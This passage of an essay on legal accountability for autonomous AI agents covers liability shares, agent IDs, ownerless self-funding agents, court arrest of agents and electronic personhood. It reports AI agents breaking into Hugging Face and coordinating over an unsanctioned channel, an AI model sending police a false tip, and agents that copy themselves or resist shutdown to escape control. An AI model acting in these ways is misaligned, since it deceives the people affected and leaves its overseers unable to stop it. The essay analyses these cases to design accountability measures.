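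*Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) defines a party's causal contribution as the probability of the harm as things happened, minus its probability without that party's relevant decisions. The marketplace's contribution is 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80, and the search firm's is 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10. Each party that should have foreseen the harm is responsible in proportion to its contribution. Both firms should have foreseen that changing an order might bring the wrong goods. If they alone covered the hotel's €250, the marketplace would pay about €222 and the search firm about €28.

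Hu and colleagues judge foresight by what a reasonably informed party in that role should have anticipated, so a firm cannot reduce its share by leaving warnings unread. As in *The Accountability Horizon*, the shares must add up to 1, but institutions that could have closed the gap and failed to do so bear whatever the individual parties do not. Since someone can always take the remainder, the definition does not limit autonomy.

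It also leaves the size of that remainder open, so somebody still has to decide how much of the loss the two firms should cover between them. The marketplace could bear 80%, the search firm 10% and institutions 10%, or the marketplace 40%, the search firm 5% and institutions 55%. Both divisions keep the two firms' shares in proportion to their contributions.

The subtraction fails when either of two mistakes is enough to cause the loss. Suppose either the missing word or the added phrase alone would have brought long-life milk 90 times in 100. Correcting only one would then change nothing, so each firm's contribution would be zero and institutions would bear the whole loss. Du and Chen instead use a version of Chockler and Halpern's measure, which would give each firm a degree of responsibility of 1/2. A court could also avoid the calculation by holding the firms jointly liable, each for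 the full €250.

Hu and colleagues also tested whether records can be used to warn of failure while an agent is still working. On four sets of agent tasks, their monitors were much better than chance, and better than an untrained language model, at identifying runs that would fail. In web browsing, for example, agents that kept returning to the home page early on were at high risk of failing, while agents that retraced their steps late in a task usually succeeded. Hu and colleagues themselves decided who was at fault for the warning signs the monitor detected. They attributed a badly aimed search to the developer of the search tool, and a detour to an outside search engine to the platform's operator.

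### Agents without identifiers and stolen identifiers

Someone who downloads an open model and runs it on their own computer has no host to issue an ID. Chan and colleagues suggest an automatic service for such users, like the one that gives websites free security certificates. Warner's draft would treat people who run their own agents as providers, who would have to register before using the platforms' special interfaces. Both ideas would help honest users prove who they are, but neither would have exposed the operator in the matplotlib case, who had good reason not to request an ID or register.

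Websites could refuse to serve agents without an ID, but an agent that controls an ordinary browser can look like a person. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that Warner's bill does not address such agents. Sites have traditionally used puzzles and patterns of mouse movement to keep software out, but Chan and colleagues expected AI to learn to imitate people. A site might eventually have to ask everyone for identification, including the anonymous human volunteers who contribute to projects like matplotlib. Chan and colleagues therefore recommended in 2024 that agents without IDs still have access to services, perhaps with a limit on their number of requests.

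A false identification may be worse than none. If a thief copies the hotel's secret key, the thief's agent can send the wholesalers a false message with the hotel's valid signature, and the dairy will sue the wrong business. Du and Chen's guarantees assume that nobody steals a key. Chan and colleagues warn that innocent users may lack the expertise to show what went wrong, so IDs should not be the only evidence in an investigation. Grants that expire quickly or work only once reduce what a thief can do. The hotel would also need a quick way to report the theft, and the wholesalers would have to check for such reports before trusting a message.

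### Harms that no single agent causes

Records are least useful when each agent behaves acceptably and the harm comes from their combined behavior. Suppose 200 hotels have agents that postpone buying milk whenever they expect the price to fall. One Monday, the agents all see unsold milk at the wholesalers and wait. This leaves more milk unsold, so they wait again on Tuesday, and by Thursday the dairy has to pour it away. The agents have exchanged no messages and broken no rules, and removing any one of them would have made almost no difference.

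Du and Chen's system could not reconstruct this, because it assumes that agents influence one another only through recorded messages, whereas these agents did so through the market. Hu and colleagues would look to whichever institution could have prevented the harm, such as a marketplace that could see all 200 hotels holding back. But even perfect records from the hotels would not identify anyone the dairy could sue.

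Agents can also communicate through channels nobody expects them to use. Davis Wright Tremaine reports that in the break-in at Hugging Face, more than 1,200 of OpenAI's agents used an unsanctioned message board and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. The research group METR later counted the messages, so a record existed, but an auditor who examined only the channels OpenAI intended the agents to use would have missed the coordination.

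Coordination can even make an innocent agent look guilty. Du and Chen describe a malicious agent that issues a harmful command whenever it receives a particular message from an innocent one. The harm would not have happened without that message, so a simple test of causation would implicate the innocent agent. Their system therefore finds an agent culpable only if it broke a duty registered in advance. This protects agents that follow the rules, but if no registered duty covers a harm, the system may find no agent culpable for it.

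### The privacy cost

An agent that carries the same ID everywhere is easy to track. Chan and colleagues compare IDs to the cookies that advertisers use to follow people across websites. A personal agent might visit a pharmacy, a divorce lawyer and a political campaign, and anyone who combined the records of all three could learn a lot about its owner. Companies could refuse to deal with some people's agents because of misleading statistics, and sellers or political groups could try to influence particular agents. The host's list of which ID belongs to which customer would be valuable to thieves, and a government could demand it to find its critics.

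Agent IDs could work like car number plates, which offer a reasonable compromise. Anyone can write down a plate number, but a stranger cannot normally learn the owner's name from it. A wholesaler could see that an agent has a registered owner and a valid grant, but only the host would know the owner's name and would disclose it under a court order. Agents could change their IDs between unrelated tasks so that a pharmacy and a lawyer, for example, could not match their records. Chan and colleagues would focus any ID requirement on agents that make large payments or contact people, where the potential harm is greatest. An agent that only reads public web pages has much less need for an ID.

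### A defendant, but no control and no money

Requiring AI purchasing agents to carry identification would place a condition on their autonomy without capping it. The requirement would become more valuable as supervision decreased, because no employee would remember what the agent had done.

Identification would give the dairy a defendant and evidence, but it would not stop the agent from lying. An Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip even though its ownership was never in doubt. The small electricity company could sign every message its agents sent and still be unable to pay for the blackout. To prevent or repair such harms, someone also needs the power to stop the agent and enough money or insurance to cover the damage, and the person or firm that the records lead to has to exist.

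## Agents with no owner, and whether an agent could answer for itself

If the hotel closed and forgot about its purchasing agent, the agent would stop when the hotel's prepaid server shut down. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder case, in which an agent earns enough to pay for its own servers, keeps running for years after its owner's death, and then harms someone. The hotel's agent could end up like this if it found cheap milk for small cafés on commission and kept the money in a cryptocurrency account. Suppose it did, and then told the wholesalers again that the dairy had failed a hygiene inspection.

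Legally, the agent would probably still belong to somebody. A dead person's property passes to their heirs, and in England the property of a dissolved company passes to the Crown. But the heirs may not know that the agent exists, or may lack the secret key to its account. In either case, the dairy could not rely on them to control the agent.

The arrangements that kept the hotel answerable would fail here. The dairy could use a signed identifier to trace the agent to its owner, but the owner is dead. If the owner had been careless, the dairy might have a claim against the estate, but the heirs may have divided it years before the agent sent the email. A liability insurer pays what its policyholder owes, and this agent has no policyholder. Charging for harm has no effect when nobody who could change the agent has to pay.

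Leibo and colleagues consider whether the law could simply require every agent to have an owner, who may change or delete it, or a guardian, who manages its affairs as directors manage a company's. They reply that either can disappear, and they expect this to happen often. This can happen without criminals being involved. In one of their examples, an industry comes to trust an AI system to settle disputes, the system outlives its owner, and its once harmless decisions become harmful as the world changes.

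### What exists at the end of 2026

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe four levels of independence in *Self-Sovereign Agent*. At the first, a person pays for the agent's accounts and servers. At the second, the agent covers its own costs, but a hosting company can still shut it down. At the third, the agent copies itself to new servers faster than anyone removes the copies. At the fourth, it also revises its own methods when conditions change. No agent had reached the fourth level when they wrote in April 2026.

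Covering costs is harder than earning money. An agent's income has to pay for its model, tools, servers and transaction fees, including for failed attempts. An agent that costs $1 an hour, which Qu and colleagues cite as a low figure, must earn $168 every week. They also cite a user's report that an agent made about $200 in a week by publishing over 2,000 blog posts. That would cover a week at $1 an hour, provided the websites that paid for the posts did not close the agent's account.

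The platform iLands tried something similar on a large scale. People create agents there that look for paid work. Koebler (2026), in *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide*, reported that the agents emailed journalists, lawyers and academics with offers of work such as describing what is visible on street maps. Jeff Sebo, a philosopher who studies AI consciousness, received about 40 emails in a week. Many of the agents wrote that they were earning nothing.

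In a statement reproduced by Smith (2026), the founder, Kaixin Tang, said that more than 27,000 agents were each using about 23 cents' worth of computing a day. A new agent started with between $3 and $10, enough for roughly two to six weeks, and went dormant if its balance reached zero. Tang reported only 173 dormant agents but added that the company was covering much of the cost, so the low number is little evidence of what agents earn. Some agents do find customers. Bronsdon (2026), in *I Paid an AI Agent $8 to Write About its 'Life'*, describes a commission that would pay for about five weeks of average use.

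By 23 October, iLands' *The User-Generated Agent Network* was advertising 77,508 active agents. "Active" means switched on, whether or not the agent earns enough to cover its costs. Looking for its own work does not make an agent ownerless, because a person created each one and a company hosts them. When Sebo complained, Tang apologised, and iLands added a way to unsubscribe.

Claims of independence are also common in cryptocurrency. Yu, Zhao and Sui (2026), in *Paper Agents, Paper Gains*, examined ten projects that advertised AI for investment. Only three actively traded with pooled funds, and even where the trades were public, outsiders could not tell whether software or a person had started them. Identifiable teams or organisations ran all ten. In a partly overlapping group of 11 agent funds, people who had bought tokens tied to the agents lost a combined $191.7 million. *Toward Web 4.0*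 (2026) similarly concludes that agents seeking the highest returns tend to speculate in tokens rather than provide useful services.

The systems closest to Leibo and colleagues' case run partly on blockchains, shared records that many independent computers maintain. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) discusses Spore.fun, an experiment that began in 2024. Its agents hold their own money, sell tokens to pay for their computing, and create successors. Sealed hardware can keep an agent's keys secret even from the person who launched it. But Qu and colleagues observe that most such agents depend on a single source of income, usually the sale of joke currencies.

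*Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) describes another project, an agent on the Solana blockchain whose developers permanently surrendered their power to change its rules on 2 August 2026. The operator still pays the agent's fees and can stop it by turning off a program it needs or by withholding a signature. Neither project is a documented case of an agent that supports itself with nobody left in charge. But agents have become much more capable since some of these experiments began, so the experiments' poor earnings are weak evidence about the next few years.

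### Two court cases about software without an owner

Courts have dealt with people who said that nobody was in charge of their software. The company bZeroX ran a platform for trading cryptocurrency with borrowed money. In 2021 its founders handed control to a decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, in which holders of a digital token vote on what the software does. One founder said that they would then be unable to comply if regulators asked them to.

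The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, an American regulator, sued the organisation in 2022 under its new name, Ooki DAO, and delivered the papers through the help chat and discussion forum on the organisation's website. A federal judge in California treated the voters as an unincorporated association, a group that people can sue even though it has never registered. He also had the regulator serve the two founders, who still held tokens. Nobody came to defend the organisation, and in June 2023 the judge ordered it to pay $643,542, banned it from trading and told it to take down its website.

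If token holders voted on what the café agent should do, the dairy could therefore argue that they formed an organisation it could sue. In 2023, another federal judge in California let victims of a $55 million theft pursue a claim that the token holders behind the same software were partners, who can be personally liable for a group's debts. But neither ruling followed a full trial, and an order to pay does little good if the organisation has no money that can be recovered. The approach also doesn't help once the voters have lost interest and left.

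*Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024) concerned software that its makers could no longer control. Tornado Cash mixes people's cryptocurrency deposits to hide where the money came from. The US Treasury sanctioned it in 2022, citing its use by North Korean hackers, and six users sued. The sanctions law allowed the government to block property in which a foreign person or organisation had an interest. A federal appeals court held that some of Tornado Cash's programs were not property, because nobody could own them, change them or prevent others from using them. The judges left it to Congress to update the law, and the Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

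The decision interpreted one sanctions law and did not settle who is liable for harm, but it suggests that a court would struggle to seize code that nobody can control. Tornado Cash's programs run on every computer that maintains the blockchain. Most AI agents would be easier for a court to act against, because they need a large model running on somebody's hardware, and the money in an agent's account is property even if its code is not. The people behind Tornado Cash could also still be prosecuted. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Roman Storm, one of the developers, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, though it could not agree on two more serious charges.

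### Arresting the agent

Leibo and colleagues propose that where no owner can be found, the agent itself should be the defendant. They base this on maritime law, which lets a claimant sue a ship because its owner may live abroad or hide behind a chain of companies. A court can arrest the ship in port and, if nobody pays, sell it to satisfy the claim. This does not depend on ships having minds. A court could similarly take an ownerless agent's money or order that its software be stopped.

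A ship is worth arresting because it is expensive and exists in only one place. The café agent may be little more than a free model with a page of instructions, which nobody would pay much to own. A court could take its money only by obtaining the key or by ordering whoever issues the currency to freeze it. Leibo and colleagues suggest giving courts something more useful to seize, a registration certificate that agents would need to do business. This would work only if the wholesalers and hosting companies turned away unregistered agents.

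The agent could also copy itself and register again under a new name. Leibo and colleagues compare this to a "phoenix company", which people set up to carry on a failed firm's business without its debts. They propose recording each agent's descent from earlier ones, so that a copy inherits its predecessor's bad reputation.

Even a successful arrest of the café agent would probably deter less than the arrest of a ship. A shipowner loses money every day the ship sits in port, and usually offers security to get it back. The café agent has no owner who would be more careful for fear of arrest. Arrest could still stop the emails and pay the dairy from whatever was in the account, and those are good reasons to allow it.

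### Collateral and reputation

A deposit can provide money for damages before anything goes wrong. In ancient Rome, a slave owner could let a slave do business with a separate fund, the *peculium*, which limited how much the owner had to pay if the business failed. Leibo and colleagues suggest a modern version, in which an agent must have reserved capital or insurance to cover the damage it may cause.

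Suppose the café agent has $2,000 and could make $500 by telling a lie about the dairy that would cost the dairy $20,000. A court has a one in ten chance of finding out and taking everything the agent has. The expected penalty is $200, so the lie is profitable. If the agent also had $10,000 in a locked deposit, the expected penalty would rise to $1,200 and the lie would be unprofitable. The agent might move its $2,000 to a copy of itself before the court acted, but it could not move the deposit, so the dairy would recover at least half of its loss if its claim succeeded.

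This deters the agent only if it chooses actions by weighing expected gains against losses. An agent built to make a profit might do that. Another might finish its task regardless of what happened to its money, and then the deposit would compensate the dairy but not prevent the lie. A rule that shut the agent down whenever its deposit fell below $10,000 would at least prevent further lies, whatever the agent's goals.

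An agent without an owner still needs somebody to provide its first deposit. Xu (2026), in *The Agent Economy*, wants agents to do business without any human sponsor, but accepts that they start with no assets and that nobody can meaningfully imprison or fine them. Xu proposes that they offer their reputation as collateral, using a public score based on past work. A lower score might warn the next café about an agent, and an agent that needed customers might try to protect its score. But a lower score would not compensate the dairy, which was never a customer, for its lost milk.

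### Electronic persons and private-law rights

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a legal status under which the most sophisticated autonomous robots might, in the long run, become "electronic persons" responsible for making good any damage they caused. The same resolution asked the Commission to consider compulsory insurance and a compensation fund, which would have supplied the money to pay claims. With the new status alone, an injured party could have sued the electronic person but recovered no more than it owned. In 2020 the Parliament reversed its position and resolved that AI systems have no legal personality.

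The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein offer a different reason to give AI systems legal standing. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), they argue that powerful future systems whose goals conflict with those of humans should have a limited set of private-law rights: to make contracts, own property and sue when others wrong them.

Their argument uses game theory, which can be illustrated with invented numbers. Suppose humans and an AI system each receive 3 if they leave one another alone. If one side attacks by surprise, it receives 4 and the other receives 0. If both attack, each receives 1. Each side then does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would prefer peace to war. Now suppose the AI system can own property and make contracts that courts enforce. Peace then also brings trade, and each side receives 5. Attacking a peaceful partner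 still earns only 4, so neither side has a reason to attack first. Each would still attack if it expected the other to, so rights make peace possible but don't guarantee it.

On this view, a court could seize the system's property, and the system would lose all of its future trade by fighting. Leibo and colleagues conclude that an AI system with nothing to lose has no reason to fear a penalty. This may be right for a system with lasting goals that needs money to pursue them. It is much less convincing for the café agent unless someone shows that it behaves differently when its money is at risk. Property would also make an uncooperative system harder to control, because the system could buy more servers and hire people to help it.

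### Liability shields and the replies

The strongest resistance to electronic persons comes from people who fear that humans would use them to avoid liability. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant argued this in *Of, for, and by the People* (2017). Suppose the law let the hotel register its purchasing agent as a person with €1,000 of its own. The dairy might then have to sue the agent instead of the hotel and recover at most €1,000, while the hotel kept the savings from years of cheap milk.

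Bryson, Diamantis and Grant point to the International Tin Council, an intergovernmental organisation that ran out of money in 1985. British courts held that the Council was a separate legal person, so its creditors could not sue the governments that had created it.

An expert group advising the European Commission reached a similar conclusion in 2019. It saw no need to give AI systems legal personality, because existing people and organisations could answer for the harm they cause. It added that an electronic person would need its own funds, which would in effect limit how much a victim could recover. Victims would then sue the people behind it, as they already do with companies that have no money.

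Waltermann (2021) replies in *On the legal responsibility of artificially intelligent agents* that holding an AI system responsible does not require releasing anyone else from responsibility. Legal responsibility is a human construct, so people can design it to let the dairy sue both the agent and the hotel. Qu and colleagues recommend much the same. Courts could freeze or seize an agent's funds, while anyone who materially helped to launch it or profited from it would remain liable.

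This answers the objection about shields, but it also removes most of the reason for making the hotel's agent a person. If the hotel remains fully liable, making the agent a person adds only the money in the agent's account. List's suggestion that an AI system could become a moral agent does not change this, since the dairy would still need someone with enough money to pay it.

Several American states have ruled out personhood for AI in advance: Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. These laws prevent people from avoiding liability by shifting it to an AI, but they don't help the victim of an ownerless agent, because they remove the agent as a possible defendant without providing another. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would go further and make an AI system's owner or user responsible for the harm it causes. That would help the dairy against the hotel but not against an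 agent whose owner had died.

Company law may also offer a way around such bans. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that a person could set up an American limited liability company, write an agreement that leaves its decisions to software, and then withdraw so that the company has no members. The company would be the legal person, not the software. Other scholars doubt that courts would accept this. If courts did, the dairy could sue the company but could recover only the money its founder had left there or the software had earned.

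If the law accepted an ownerless agent as the only defendant, it would reward people who avoid liability by launching an agent anonymously and keeping no formal connection with it. The objection about shields therefore matters here too, although it seems not to apply when an agent truly has no owner, because nobody is hiding behind it.

### Forbidding release without an owner

Every agent has someone who released it, even if nobody is in charge of it later. Whoever released it knew that people die and companies close, so people can judge the choice to launch an agent that will outlast them all, much as they judge a drunk driver's choice to drive. The reworded premise 1 requires a person or firm who can explain and repair a serious harm, and someone who will pay for it. An agent designed to run without anyone in charge cannot meet that requirement for long.

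Accountability therefore supports a ban on releasing an agent unless a person or firm answers for it, can stop it, and has planned for when they can no longer do so. Hu and Fangting compare such a rule to laws against abandoning animals, since nobody answers for the damage feral animals do.

Hu and Fangting also test such a rule by imagining it as a technical standard from 2035. Every agent on a blockchain must have a human owner and a named heir. When a registry confirms that the owner has died, the heir can claim the agent. If the heir does not, verified humans vote on a new owner, and if too few vote, the agent passes to a common pool. Hu and Fangting then look for ways to defeat their own rule. Thieves could bribe witnesses to declare a living owner dead and take the owner's agents. Anyone who stood to gain a valuable agent would have a reason to kill its owner. An agent might pay people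 to pass identity checks on its behalf, and so become its own heir.

Several of these problems arise because the rule depends on proof of death. A simpler rule for agents on ordinary servers would be an expiry date. The hosting company would stop the agent unless its owner renewed it every three months, for example. If the owner had died, the agent would stop without anyone having to prove the death. A living owner who forgot to renew would lose a few days of the agent's work. An industry that relied on an agent to settle disputes could arrange for another firm to take over the agent before it expired.

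An expiry date would not stop an agent from using a false owner, or a real one with no money. The rule would need something like the British requirement that the firm behind a driverless car be reputable and financially sound, perhaps with a deposit for smaller owners. If nobody could switch an agent off, as on some blockchains, the rule would have to apply before release, because nobody could enforce it afterwards.

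Qu and colleagues doubt that legal penalties can prevent such releases, since some people will act anonymously, out of malice or as an experiment. A ban probably would not stop everyone, but their account of how agents survive shows why partial enforcement would still help. If an agent starts five copies a week and hosting companies remove six, its numbers fall, even if nobody identifies who launched it. The law could require hosts and model providers to cut off an agent once they learn that nobody answers for it. Hu and Fangting add that companies issuing cryptocurrencies tied to ordinary money could freeze its funds.

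When an agent has no known owner, courts should be able to seize whatever money they find under its control and use it to pay the victims, as they do with the proceeds from selling a seized ship. This needs a legal procedure for claims against property without a known owner, but it doesn't require giving the agent any rights.

A defender of a ceiling on autonomy might argue that an agent with enough freedom could become ownerless by copying itself to places its owner cannot reach. That is a good reason to contain powerful agents securely. But an escaped agent can still have an owner, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. Its victims can still turn to that owner unless the owner cannot be found or no longer exists.

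*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an agent's ability to act on what it perceives and learns from its ability to resist tampering and shutdown, and points out that a cryptocurrency account provides neither. Such a ban is directed at agents that nobody can stop or answer for, so it would do little to restrict the first ability, which is the kind of autonomy that matters to the hotel. The hotel's agent could still bargain all night, write its own programs and copy itself, provided that the hotel could stop every copy and answered for what they did. A far simpler program that sent the same false email every hour would break the ban if its maker had released it and left nobody to answer for it.
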